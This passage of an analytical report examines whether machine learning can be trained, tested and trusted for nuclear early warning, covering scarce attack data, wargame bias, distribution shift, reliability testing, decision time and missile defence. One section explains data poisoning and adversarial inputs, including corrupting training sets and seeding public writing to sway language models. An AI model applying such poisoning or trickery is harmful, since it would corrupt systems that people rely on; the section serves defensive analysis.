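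The model's biggest weakness is its estimate of the chance that a leader would launch. For a crisis, it treats every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely, because no relevant case exists. For calm periods, it uses one case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, and a formula that gives an average chance of one in three. The model counts that case as a decision not to launch. If the alarm never reached Yeltsin, he made no such decision, and dropping the case would raise the average to one in two. Both figures seem far too high for a calm period, but the model has no data to correct them.

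Other assumptions may make the estimates too low. The model treats the timing of false alarms as unrelated to crises, although crises bring more exercises, more aircraft on alert and more nervous staff. It also leaves out many ways the system could fail. Its American alarm data are from 1977 to 1983, and it assumes the Russian system works roughly the same way.

The absence of such a war so far is only weak evidence about whether an annual probability of 2% is right. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without one are enough to reject an annual probability above about 8%, but at 2% there would still be a 47% chance of getting through those years without a war. They also compare their result with Martin Hellman's estimate of about 1% a year for nuclear war from all causes. The two are similar, but their model uses Hellman's figure for the frequency of crises, so the agreement is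 not independent confirmation.

The model is a poor guide to how much AI would help by reducing false alarms. When Barrett and colleagues lower the false-alarm rate, the estimated risk of war falls by less than one might expect. This is mainly because the model treats past alarms that staff stopped before they reached a leader as evidence that staff can stop the next one. With fewer such alarms, there is less of this evidence, so the estimated chance that staff will fail is higher.

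## Can a machine-learning system be trained and tested for an attack that has never happened?

Engineers can train a program to recognise a missile launch because they have recordings of many launches, and they can test it on recordings they kept out of training. They have no recordings of a large nuclear attack or of a leader deciding how to respond to one. They need substitutes for those, mainly simulations and wargames, so a good test result shows only that the program handles the substitutes well.

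### Which data exist

Satellites have detected rocket exhaust for more than half a century, and radars have tracked many of the same rockets. Together they have recorded missile tests, space launches and, in recent years, Russian missile attacks on Ukraine and Iranian attacks on Israel. Harmless events, which caused many of the routine warning conferences of 1979 and 1980, are even more common.

Tamburrini (2023) warns in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI* that a shortage of nuclear launch data may make a trained warning system less accurate. The shortage matters less for detecting a single missile, because a missile test with a dummy warhead produces much the same heat and flight path as a nuclear launch and is therefore a good training example. The shortage becomes serious in the steps after detection.

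| What the program has to judge | Real examples | What nobody has recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Is this hot spot a rocket? | Missile tests, space launches, recent wars | Motors that an adversary has never tested in view |
| Where is it going? | Radar tracks of the same launches | Hundreds of warheads and decoys arriving together |
| Is it a nuclear attack? | Harmless events and false alarms | A real nuclear missile attack |
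| What will the other side's leader do? | Crises that ended without nuclear use | A decision made under nuclear attack |

Even good data leave gaps that designers have to fill with assumptions. Falcone's example is software that plans American retaliation and has to allow for Chinese missile submarines that satellites have not seen in port. Counting all of these submarines as a threat will make the software overestimate the danger if some can't yet fire nuclear missiles, while leaving them out will make it underestimate the danger if they are ready sooner than expected.

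### Simulated attacks

To simulate what a satellite would see, engineers calculate how much heat a rocket gives off, how much of it the atmosphere absorbs and how the sensor turns the rest into a signal. They then add clouds, sunlight and noise. A classifier trained on the result also learns any mistakes in the simulation.

Suppose engineers train a classifier on 100,000 real recordings of harmless events and 100,000 simulated recordings of missiles. The real recordings contain faint noise from the satellite's electronics, and the simulated noise is slightly too smooth. The classifier could separate the two groups by the noise alone and score 100% on a test with the same mix of real and simulated recordings. It would then classify a real missile as harmless, because the recording of that missile would also contain real noise.

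Engineers can catch this mistake by testing the classifier on real missile launches. They can prevent it by adding simulated exhaust to real background recordings. They can also make the classifier less dependent on the simulator's details by varying uncertain quantities, such as the motor's temperature, over a wide range.

These checks work because there are real launches to compare with the simulated ones, but there has never been a real attack by 300 missiles to compare with a simulated one. In such an attack, the exhaust plumes might overlap in the satellite's picture, and nuclear explosions at high altitude might disturb the radars. Engineers can include both effects in a simulation, but they have to estimate the second from theory and from high-altitude nuclear tests that ended in 1962. If they overlook an effect, it will be missing from every attack they simulate, however many they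 generate.

### What wargames can teach

Political-military wargames, in which people play the leaders of each side in an invented crisis, could supply examples of decisions. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Pauly (2018) studied the records of 26 such games that American officials played between 1958 and 1972. Falcone expects engineers to train nuclear decision software on wargame data, but gives three reasons why the data may be biased.

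The first is that players may decide differently when nobody will die. Falcone doubts that a game can reproduce the moral weight of using nuclear weapons. Some evidence suggests that games come closer than one might think. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of wargaming at RAND in the 1950s, finds that moral judgment did emerge when people played the games in person. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Nuclear War Games* (2024) describes a 1983 game whose players became genuinely angry. *Article Review 120* (Ludvik 2019), a review of Pauly's work, repeats a Pentagon official's remark during the Cuban missile crisis about how realistic his recent wargames had been. But a program trained only on the moves would learn nothing about the players' anger or moral doubts.

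Falcone's second concern is the red team, the players who represent the adversary. American officers may not know how Chinese or Russian leaders think, and the organisers may not let them use what they know. In Millennium Challenge 2002, an American wargame set in the Middle East, the red team under the retired general Paul Van Riper inflicted heavy losses on the US side with unconventional tactics. The organisers restarted the game and scripted most of the second round so that the United States would win. A program trained on the second round would learn that such tactics fail.

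The third is that someone else plays the president. Thomas Schelling, an economist who designed some of the Cold War games, advised presidents not to take part because he did not want people to see what a president would do in a crisis. Falcone thinks the stand-ins are too willing to use nuclear weapons. He notes that players used them in two of Pauly's 26 games, while no real president did over the same period. He concludes that a program trained on the games would overestimate the chance of nuclear use.

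The games may well exaggerate how often leaders would use nuclear weapons, but the absence of nuclear use in real crises is weak evidence that they do. Nuclear weapons were used in two of the 26 games, or about 8%, but with so few games the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 25%. Even if leaders in real crises used nuclear weapons 8% of the time, there would be about a one in eight chance of getting through 26 crises without nuclear use.

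The choice of scenario probably matters more. In wargames about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, reported in The Republic of Agora (2024), the Chinese teams faced defeat on the island in twelve games and recommended using nuclear weapons in seven. According to Lawyers, Guns & Money, a US-China study, apparently the same one, was designed to identify what makes nuclear use more likely and left out ethics and wider politics. In some of Pauly's games, by contrast, players may have had little reason to consider nuclear weapons. Ludvik complains that the published description of one scenario is only "Poland crisis". A program trained on the Taiwan games would predict nuclear use far more often than one trained on Pauly's, and neither could learn from the games how often real leaders would choose it.

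A program meant to learn why leaders hold back would also need labels for their reasons. Pauly found that players talked about deterrence in twelve games, practicality in nine, reputation in eight and ethics in three. Ludvik considers about a quarter of the coding decisions debatable. In one game, for instance, the players saw no real role for nuclear weapons and also feared escalation, but Pauly classified their reasoning only as deterrence. A program trained on these labels would learn Pauly's judgments as well as the players' reasoning.

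More games would help, and War on the Rocks reports that designers increasingly build some for repeated play. But data from students, though easy to collect, would probably be misleading, because Pauly found that senior officials were much more cautious than Stanford students who played similar games in the 1960s. Language models can play thousands of games, but they may behave quite differently from leaders.

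### Why a program can be confident and wrong

A program's confidence can be badly wrong under distribution shift, when it receives data unlike its training data. Suppose a satellite measures the brightness of hot spots on a scale where harmless ones average 2 and missiles average 6, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the training data contain equal numbers of each, the best classifier gives odds of e^(4(x − 4)) to 1 that a hot spot of brightness x is a missile.

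| Brightness | Odds that it is a missile | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 4.55 | 9 to 1 | 0.9 |
| 6 | About 3,000 to 1 | 0.9997 |
| 10 | About 26 billion to 1 | 0.99999999996 |

This classifier is perfectly calibrated on data like its training data. Suppose that sunlight reflects off a high cloud, as probably happened in September 1983, and the brightness is 10. Only about one missile in 30,000 is that bright, but the classifier gives the reading a higher score than a typical missile's. This is because its formula compares only two explanations, a missile and the kinds of harmless event in the training data, and a brightness of 10 fits the second even worse than the first.

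Classifiers that use many more measurements can fail in the same way. Falcone describes an experiment in which an image classifier labelled a picture of static as a lion with 99.99% confidence.

One remedy is a second program that checks whether an input resembles the training data. In the example, it could flag any hot spot more than three standard deviations from both averages, which would catch the reflection but flag almost no ordinary missiles. Engineers can also train several classifiers separately and flag inputs on which they disagree.

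A reliable check is much harder to build for real sensor data, because an input can be unusual in a way the check doesn't measure. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) cites research which found that AI models are often brittle at the edge of their competence and that this edge is hard to predict. The paper warns that a military system could pass a prototype demonstration in the field and still fail on inputs unlike its training data.

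Even a perfect check would show only that the officers should not rely on the score. A new missile with an unusually hot motor could also have a brightness of 10. A large nuclear attack would be unfamiliar too, so the officers would need other evidence to tell it from a rare reflection. Knowing not to rely on the score is still better than getting a confident wrong answer. Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues (2021), in *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control*, worry that a heavily optimised command system might fail to recognise an unexpected event and keep making rapid recommendations.

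Engineers can check the calibration of a program that estimates the chance that a hot spot is a missile, because some hot spots are missiles. They can't check its estimates of the chance of a nuclear attack, because there have been only a handful of serious alarms, all false. Estimating a 1% chance of attack for each alarm would fit that record, and so would estimating 0.001%.

### Poisoned data and deliberate tricks

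An adversary may also try to make the program fail. Falcone describes data poisoning, which corrupts the training examples, and adversarial inputs, which an attacker designs to fool the finished program.

Russia could poison the training data for an American missile-warning classifier through the way it tests its missiles, as well as by hacking into computers to change files. Most American recordings of Russian missiles come from launches that Russia chose to carry out. If Russia flew its tests differently from the way it would fly in a war, the classifier could learn the wrong pattern. But Russia's own engineers would learn less from unrealistic tests.

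Language models are open to a similar influence because they learn from public writing. War on the Rocks suggests that nuclear strategists may now have a responsibility to consider how their writing affects AI systems' understanding of nuclear war. Propagandists could also write material intended to influence these systems.

Adversarial inputs work because many tiny changes can add up. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1, and the sum is the natural logarithm of the odds that the picture shows a missile. An attacker can raise every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lower every other pixel by 0.01, which adds 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10 to the sum. This multiplies the odds by about 22,000, though no pixel has changed enough for a person to notice. Deep networks are more complicated than a single sum, but they can have the same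 weakness. Tamburrini reports that researchers used small changes to make classifiers mistake school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles.

An adversary trying to fool a satellite would have to change the heat that reaches it, which is harder to control than the pixels of a stored picture. But Falcone notes that attackers don't need access to the program or its training data.

Engineers can guard against poisoning by recording where each training example came from, limiting who can change the files and comparing simulated launches with real ones. Training the system on adversarial inputs they create themselves also helps, but mainly against similar tricks. In 2019, Falcone quoted an assessment that there was no known way to protect an algorithm fully. Mishra and Reiner expected in 2025 that robustness against such attacks would improve within four to five years, but they listed it among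 the technical problems that might take longer to solve for military use. Both judgments are general, and neither includes a measured success rate for attacks on a missile-warning classifier.

### How long would a test take?

Suppose a government wants to be 95% confident that a program gives a false alarm at most once in 100 years on average. If false alarms occur at random at a constant rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). A program that just meets the standard has a λ of 0.01. To rule out anything worse with 95% confidence, the test must be so long that this borderline program would get through it without a false alarm only 5% of the time:

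e^(−0.01T) = 0.05, so T = 100 × ln 20 ≈ 300 years

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, T years without a failure support a failure rate of at most about 3/T. The test must also be representative, with the program receiving the same mix of inputs as it would in use.

If the test produces one false alarm, the time needed rises to about 474 years. A program would also have to be far better than the standard to have a good chance of passing. It would need a true rate of about one false alarm every 1,300 years to have an 80% chance of getting through 300 years without one.

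NASA researchers found the same problem in testing aircraft software. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that engineers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years. Extra copies would help even less in testing a warning system, because copies connected to the same satellites would all receive the same data, whereas aircraft fly through different weather.

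*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that someone with no prior opinion who has seen a system run for t₀ years without a failure should give a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) to another t years without one. After ten years without a false alarm, the chance of another 100 years without one would be about 9%. After 300 years, it would be 75%.

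A government could be confident in the program sooner if it had other strong reasons to trust it, such as the success of earlier programs built in the same way. Another of Littlewood and Strigini's formulas gives the next program an 11/12 chance, or about 92%, of meeting the standard if ten earlier ones all met it. But the government would first have to establish that those ten had met it.

Retraining makes the problem worse. Littlewood and Strigini point out that repairing software can introduce a new fault, and that a long period without failures seems to be the only way to become confident that it hasn't. Retraining a neural network can change all its adjustable numbers at once. A government that retrained its classifier every year would never have more than a year's experience with the version in use.

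How well a test measures missed attacks depends on the number of attacks in it, rather than the number of years it covers. To show with 95% confidence that a program misses at most 1% of attacks, engineers would need to test it on 299 independent attacks, and it would have to detect all of them. A simulated attack with 300 missiles would count as one test, because a single wrong assumption in the simulator could affect every missile.

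Less demanding claims can be tested. If a program ran for about three and a half years without a false alarm, that would show with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate was no higher than the historical rate of roughly one serious false alarm per 10,000 hours. This would be useful but would reveal little about the much rarer failures that could affect satellite and radar data together.

### Can engineers avoid the long wait?

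One answer is to run the test faster than real time. Butler and Finelli found that this can work for systems that receive few inputs. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that normally receives one input a month could meet their aircraft standard after an average of 16 days of testing.

A program that screens satellite data continuously receives far too many inputs for this. One that produces an assessment only when officers hold a display conference would receive far fewer. Officers held about 1,500 of these conferences in 1979, so 300 years' worth would be 450,000 cases, which a computer could process in less than 13 hours at the same speed. Somebody would still have to supply 450,000 realistic, independent cases and know the right answer to each.

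In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini look back on their earlier work and agree that cheaper computers have made very long tests feasible. They say the doubt is then about the software that supplies the test cases and the method for deciding whether each answer is right. In a simulated nuclear attack, both depend on what the engineers believe an attack would look like.

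Engineers could test the program on old recordings instead. If it processed 30 years of real data that nobody had used to train or adjust it, and raised no false alarms, the result would support a claim of no more than one false alarm in ten years. This is far short of one in 100 years, but more credible than a better figure from a simulator. Some of the recordings might not be representative, though, because newer satellites produce different data from older ones.

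Another approach is to keep finding and fixing faults until the trend in failures suggests that the program is good enough. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures from testing a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. The most frequent faults tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that extremely high reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way.

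Engineers can also test the parts separately and calculate the reliability of the whole. For example, they can test a rocket detector on real launches even if they can't test the complete system on a real attack. The calculation is simple only if the parts fail independently, and Littlewood and Strigini report experiments in which separately written programs did not. An input that is difficult for one program tends to be difficult for the others. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, say that an accurate analysis is practical only when few parts interact and their failures affect each other in simple ways. That condition is hard to meet for a system such as Pathfinder, which, according to Mishra and Reiner, combines data from more than 300 sensors for NORAD.

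It may be more useful to limit what the program can do. Littlewood and Strigini note that engineers can prove that a system will produce a certain output only if two modules agree. A small piece of ordinary code could therefore block any "confirmed attack" message unless the satellite and radar modules had both reported an attack. The proof would cover every possible input, so engineers would not need 300 years of testing to establish this property. But the proof would apply to a formal description of the system, so a faulty chip like the one in 1980 could still corrupt the message after the check. The check also would not help if both modules were wrong.

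Supporters of AI can also point out that nobody has tested human crews on a real nuclear attack, which is a fair objection to demanding 300 years of evidence only from software. In roughly 60 years of American missile warning, staff have caught every known false alarm before it reached a presidential decision. By the rule of three, that record can only rule out a rate higher than about one missed false alarm every 20 years, and the people, sensors and procedures have changed many times over that period.

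But the crews have a record of dealing with real surprises, including the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, which a new program would lack. Littlewood and Strigini observe that where people often fail, as in some kinds of surgery, even a moderately dependable machine may reduce the risk. This is a good argument for using AI to sort hot spots, where engineers can measure how often people and software make mistakes. It is a much weaker argument for using AI to judge whether a nuclear attack is under way, because nobody has measured how well people or software would do that. Running a program alongside the crews for several years, without showing them its results, would at least let engineers compare the two on the same false alarms.

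## Does faster machine analysis give leaders more time?

Faster analysis could probably give a president one to four more minutes during a missile attack from Russia. In a slower crisis, where the president wants new plans, it could save hours. The gain during an attack is small because computers already work quickly, and most of the time is spent reaching the president, reading out codes and launching the missiles. Software that helps staff dismiss a false alarm sooner may be more useful than software that speeds up the response to a real attack.

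### What the United States is using and buying

On 23 September 2025, a Space Force squadron in Colorado accepted new software for FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution), a ground system that processes data from infrared warning satellites. The squadron's parent command, Space Operations Command, announced that the software would make the system faster and more accurate. The announcement does not mention AI, but the contractor, SciTec (2025), quotes one of its executives as saying that FORGE has "AI/ML throughout the stack", meaning at every level of the software, and that it detects "more and stealthier threats sooner". SciTec gives no figures for how much sooner, or for how many extra false alarms the added sensitivity causes.

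More detail is available about a smaller project, False Track Reduction using Machine Learning. Sodders (2023) reports in *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* that Space Force staff tracked more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. That works out at about five real events a month. The software uses dozens of features of each track, such as speed and altitude, to classify it immediately as real or false. In a trial on more than 100,000 tracks, it could have removed 80% of the false ones without discarding any real event. Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, names Northrop Grumman as the developer and says the software was due to enter use in 2025. C4ISRNET adds that it might also work with other infrared satellites.

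At 6,500 tracks a month, staff have a new one to look at about every seven minutes. If the software worked as well in service as in the trial, they would have one about every 33 minutes. But the two projects have opposite effects on the number of false tracks. If a more sensitive system tripled that number, removing 80% of them would still leave 60% as many as before.

The Pentagon also wants software that combines many kinds of data. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a request for proposals due by 24 September 2026, lists live video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports as inputs. Results should appear within 5 seconds of the data arriving, and ideally within 2. Each result should come with a confidence score and a record of its sources. The software should send its output straight to other machines and work with or without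 an analyst checking each alert. The request does not show that anyone can meet these requirements.

Despite this activity, nuclear uses of AI do not seem to be a priority. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who write about military AI, told War on the Rocks (2026) that these uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The Pentagon was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. However, AI was starting to be used in the cyber defence of nuclear networks, and Mishra and Reiner expect nuclear uses to keep growing.

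Much less is public about Russia and China. Some Chinese analysts hope that AI will filter out false alarms, but their hope is not evidence that machine learning already processes Chinese warning data. Russia's best-known automated system is Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", which Soviet engineers built to get a launch order to the missiles even if an attack had killed the leadership. Leaders who trust Perimeter have less reason to decide before the warheads land, so it eases the shortage of time without speeding up analysis. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a conversation with two former US officials, covers why Russia might need an automated chain of command when the United States does not. But Perimeter is much older than today's machine learning, so it is poor evidence of how Russia uses machine learning now.

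### The argument that AI buys time

Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* reports a January 2025 debate in which Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official, argued that every minute staff spend working out what is happening leaves leaders a minute less to decide. She wanted computers to recognise the pattern, classify the object and calculate its path, because they can do this faster than people.

Falcone makes the same argument and cites a more ambitious idea from a 2018 RAND report, that governments might rely less on launch under attack if AI made early warning more reliable.

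Serving officers have mostly talked about other parts of the process. In 2025, Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers and land-based missiles, said that speed was probably most critical. Trevithick reports that Neuman wanted AI to choose the fastest and most secure route for a launch order when an adversary had compromised some of the networks. General Cotton of STRATCOM wanted it to process intelligence, track the state of his forces and help prepare options. Mineiro, Neuman and Cotton could all be right that AI would save time, but saving a minute on warning, a few seconds on sending an order or two hours on planning would help a president to very different degrees.

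### How many minutes could software save?

The table uses Blair's timetable for a Russian attack. The savings are rough estimates, because there are no published figures for how long the computers take within each step. The estimates assume that people still make the assessment and the decision.

| Step | Minutes | What takes the time | Possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the launch | 1 | The missile climbs into view and computers process the signal | Up to 30 seconds |
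| Assess the warning | 3 | Staff check the results with each other and with the sensor sites | 1 to 2 minutes |
| Alert the president and connect advisers | 5 | People get to a telephone | Up to 30 seconds |
| Brief the president | 1 | A commander explains the situation and the options | Up to 30 seconds |
| Prove identity and send the order | 3 | The president reads out codes and staff send the message | Up to 30 seconds |
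| Check the order and unlock the missiles | 2 | Crews follow a fixed procedure | None |
| Launch the missiles | 5 | Crews and machinery | None |
| **Total** | **20** | | **1 to 4 minutes** |

This would give the president between 8 and 14 minutes to decide, instead of between 7 and 10. A missile from a nearby submarine could still arrive before the procedure ended. The extra time would matter most if the submarine's missiles were heading for Washington and slower ones for the silos, because two more minutes would then double the president's time to decide.

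Much faster computers would add little to these figures. Computer designers use a formula called Amdahl's law for this. If computing takes up a fraction f of a process that lasts T minutes, and new software does the computing s times as fast, the process takes

T × (1 − f + f/s) minutes

Suppose that computing takes 1.5 of the 20 minutes, so f is 0.075. Software ten times as fast would cut the total to 18.65 minutes, and software a thousand times as fast would cut it to 18.5. The difference between the Defense Innovation Unit's 5-second limit and its 2-second goal is 0.25% of the 20 minutes.

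The value of the saved time also depends on when it comes. If software cut two minutes from the satellite assessment, the president would start deliberating at minute 8 instead of minute 10, but the radars might still detect nothing until minute 15. All the extra time would come while only satellites had reported an attack. A president who waited for radar confirmation would still have about two minutes afterwards. Only faster analysis of the radar track or faster sending of the order would lengthen those two minutes, so saving half a minute there would help more than saving half a minute on the satellite data.

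Staff could save more time by starting to connect the president and advisers as soon as a satellite detects a launch, while others are still assessing it. This would save up to three minutes and require no new software. A faster assessment would then save no more time, because connecting everyone takes longer than the assessment.

The drawback is that staff would sometimes call the president about false alarms. In 1979, officers held 78 display conferences about possible threats to North America, so a president who joined all of them would have had a call about every five days. If software removed 80% of these alarms, the president would get a call about every three weeks. That is still frequent, but better filtering could give leaders more time indirectly, by making it practical to involve the president earlier.

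### The larger gain in a slower crisis

Chambers and colleagues, who studied presidential decision time for Congress, expect the president and advisers to alternate between finding out what has happened and working out what to do, especially if an adversary has used only a few weapons in a regional war. Each new fact may change which options make sense. This differs from the usual picture of a single rush from warning to launch, which they reject.

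In a crisis like this, faster planning saves time in every round. If preparing options took two minutes instead of two hours, as Cotton hopes, a president who asked for three rounds of changes would wait about six minutes instead of six hours. These times cover only the preparation of the options. Cotton gave his figures as an illustration and did not claim that any tool had achieved this speed.

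Briefing and planning both seem to have room for improvement. Chambers and colleagues wrote in 2019 that, in the most urgent cases, a president would probably learn about an attack from a voice or video call. They thought this might fall short of the aids presidents get in other emergencies, such as the models used for hurricanes. The Air Force was then leading work on a display to help. Regional commands also had little practice planning operations that combined nuclear and conventional forces.

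Some of the delay may be useful, however. During a two-hour wait for options, new intelligence may arrive, allies may call, or the adversary may stop. If the options arrive in two minutes, the president can still wait, but may find it harder to explain why. Chambers and colleagues write that relieving time pressure is "not an end in itself". The purpose is a better decision, and groupthink or too much information can make a decision worse even when nobody is rushed.

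### Would leaders keep the extra time?

Other people might use up any time that AI saved. One more adviser speaking for a minute on the call would cancel out the smallest time saving estimated in the table. This is a reason to plan the call carefully, but it is a weak objection to the software, because the president may want to use that minute to hear from another adviser.

Adversaries could also cancel the gain by moving their missiles closer. The rough formula that gave the flight time between Islamabad and New Delhi gives about 9.2 minutes for a missile fired from 1,500 kilometres away and about 7.5 minutes for one fired from 1,000 kilometres away. A submarine could therefore cancel most of a two-minute gain by moving 500 kilometres closer, which would take about a day at 20 kilometres an hour. This is an objection to the software only if the American improvement causes the adversary to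 move. If the submarine was going to move closer anyway, the president would have even less time without the software.

That could happen if the new software looks like preparation for a first strike. Falcone, who supports using AI, accepts that adversaries would find it hard to tell a system that clears up uncertainty from one that helps the United States attack first. His list of uses includes tracking an adversary's mobile launchers. He suggests that promising never to use nuclear weapons first may be in America's interest, because it would reduce this danger. Software that only sorts false tracks from real ones should worry an adversary much less, since it doesn't help anyone find a target. But the Defense Innovation Unit wants one system to do both kinds of work, detecting events faster and predicting how threats will behave.

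Detecting a real attack 30 seconds earlier gives the president 30 more seconds, because the missiles land at the same time regardless of when someone detects them. Another objection, that earlier detection only makes the decision period start sooner without lengthening it, is therefore wrong for a real attack.

The objection is much stronger when AI predicts a launch before it happens. The New Republic warns that predictions used for operations "left of launch" could start an escalation before anyone has fired. Chambers and colleagues give the example of intelligence that North Korea is about to move its nuclear missile launchers out of their garrison. American leaders might feel that they had to strike before the launchers dispersed and became harder to find. That deadline would come from the warning, not from a missile's flight time. Earlier notice gives leaders more time if they use it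 to talk, move people to safety or send submarines to sea, but less if they see it as a chance to attack that will soon disappear.

RAND's hope that governments would rely less on launch under attack has a similar weakness. Better warning makes a mistaken launch less likely, so it also makes launch under attack look safer. A government that fully trusted its warning system would have less reason to wait for the first explosion before launching. Whether better warning would make a government more willing to wait probably depends on how well its weapons would survive an attack, which the software does not change.

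### Ending a false alarm sooner

The best reply to these objections is that AI could help staff dismiss false alarms earlier. A false alarm that ends before the president joins the call takes none of the president's time. Chambers and colleagues describe conferences that end this way once participants decide the warning was false. Agahi thinks AI could improve how staff verify and present information as well as how they process it.

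Barrett and colleagues' formula for unresolved alarms, e^(−w/y), lets us compare this with extra time. Suppose the president has 8 minutes to decide (w) and staff need an average of 3.5 minutes to resolve an alarm (y).

| Change | Calculation | Alarms still unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| None | e^(−8/3.5) | 10% |
| The president has 2 more minutes | e^(−10/3.5) | 6% |
| Staff resolve alarms twice as fast | e^(−8/1.75) | 1% |

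Halving the time staff need helps much more than giving the president two extra minutes. This result depends on an alarm being equally likely to end in any minute, however long it has lasted. Real alarms may become less likely to end the longer they last, because the easy ones end quickly and leave the hard ones.

Faster analysis may also fail to shorten the alarms that are hard to resolve. The alert of 3 June 1980 continued after NORAD had reported that no sensor had detected anything, because officers did not know which screen to believe and had no simple way to call off the alert. A classifier that examined satellite tracks would not have shortened this alarm, because there were no tracks. A screen showing every command post what each sensor had detected might have shortened it, and would not have needed machine learning.

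Software can also dismiss a real missile. The false-track software discarded no real event in its trial, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many real events the trial included. If the 100,000 tracks contained the usual proportion, only about 83 were real. Keeping all 83 would show, with 95% confidence, that the software discards no more than about 3.5% of real missiles. The trial may have included many more real events, but Sodders does not give the number.

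If the errors were independent, a 3.5% error rate would hardly matter in an attack by hundreds of missiles, because staff would still see nearly all of the missiles. But the software might make the same mistake with every missile of an unfamiliar type and discard them all. In the debate with Mineiro, Scharre argued that an AI warning system might perform well in peacetime and then fail in a crisis unlike anything in its training data. His argument was about AI in nuclear warning generally, but it applies especially to a filter, since staff may never see the tracks it removes. If the filter moves doubtful tracks to the bottom of a ranked list instead of deleting them, staff keep most of the time saved and can still find a missile that the software has misjudged.

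### Why shooting down a missile is different

Much of the new software serves missile defence as well as nuclear warning. Space Operations Command says the unit that runs the warning satellites also alerts missile defence forces and tells them where to look. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) treats the Defense Innovation Unit's request mainly as a missile defence project, and notes that operators in recent wars have had to decide quickly where to use a limited supply of interceptors. Northrop Grumman is working with the AI company Camgian on air and missile defence, and the defence company BAE is working with Scale AI.

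Seconds matter much more for interception. Operators don't have to connect a president to a conference, so computing may take up a large part of the available time. If an operator had a minute to act and the computers used 30 seconds of it, cutting this to 2 seconds would nearly double the time left.

A mistake also costs much less. Suppose that firing at a false track does harm F, by wasting an interceptor, and firing at a real one does good B. Firing is worthwhile if the probability p that the track is real satisfies

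p × B > (1 − p) × F, or p > F ÷ (F + B)

Suppose that a nuclear warhead landing is 1,000 times as bad as wasting an interceptor, and that an interceptor hits its target half the time. B is then 500 times F, and it makes sense to fire at anything with more than about a 0.2% chance of being real. A government that mainly fears a mistaken launch might set the threshold for nuclear retaliation at 90%. A shortage of interceptors raises the threshold for firing them, because one fired at a false track may not be available for a real warhead later. So does the risk that an adversary will mistake an interceptor for an attack. The two thresholds are still likely to be far apart.

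Using the same alerts for interception and retaliation is therefore risky. If engineers tune the software for interception, it should report many doubtful tracks, nearly all of which will be false. Missile defence crews can accept that, but staff who advise a president about retaliation need a stricter threshold, and they need to know which threshold the software is using. A confidence score helps them only if it is well calibrated.

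### The Pentagon's question to Anthropic

A dispute in early 2026 shows how easily people arguing about AI and missile attacks can treat these decisions as one. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's language model, Claude, for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic would not allow its use for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reported that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a hypothetical question. If hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Anthropic's models could stop them, would the company refuse to help because of its rule on autonomous weapons? People familiar with the administration's view said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. An Anthropic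 spokesman called this "patently false" and said that every version of the contract language the company had proposed would have allowed missile defence.

*The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (2026), a Washington Post report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, gives a slightly different version. A defence official described a single intercontinental missile instead of hypersonic ones, and placed the meeting in January instead of early December. In this account, Amodei said the Pentagon could call and the two sides would work it out. Anthropic denied this too. Outsiders cannot tell what Amodei said, because there is no public recording or transcript and the people who described his reply did so anonymously during a contract dispute.

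If he did say it, the Pentagon had a good reason to object. In Blair's timetable, just connecting the president and the main advisers takes five minutes, and a call to a company could take as long. Agreeing on the permission beforehand would avoid that delay. Both sides say they wanted an agreement covering missile defence, so they may have been closer on this point than the argument suggests.

Neither report explains what Claude would have done to stop a missile. Anthropic said that the Pentagon had used the model for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyberwarfare. None of these involves guiding an interceptor, which needs measurements and calculations within seconds. The hypothetical also does not cover retaliation. A senior defence official told the Post that a human would remain involved in every decision on whether to use nuclear weapons, and that no policy under consideration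 would give that decision to AI.

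## Can people check a machine's assessment in the time they have?

Keeping a human involved in every nuclear decision does little good if that person cannot tell a right assessment from a wrong one. In three minutes, a warning crew can check whether the satellites' own displays show the missiles that a program reports. Working out how the program reached its result, or investigating a record that someone entered years earlier, takes longer and has to be done before the alarm.

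Falcone counts the individual user as one of three main sources of vulnerability, alongside data and algorithms. Users may accept a wrong output because a machine produced it (automation bias), or reject a right one because they saw the machine fail before, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. A reviewer can avoid one of these errors entirely by always approving or always rejecting the output, but not both.

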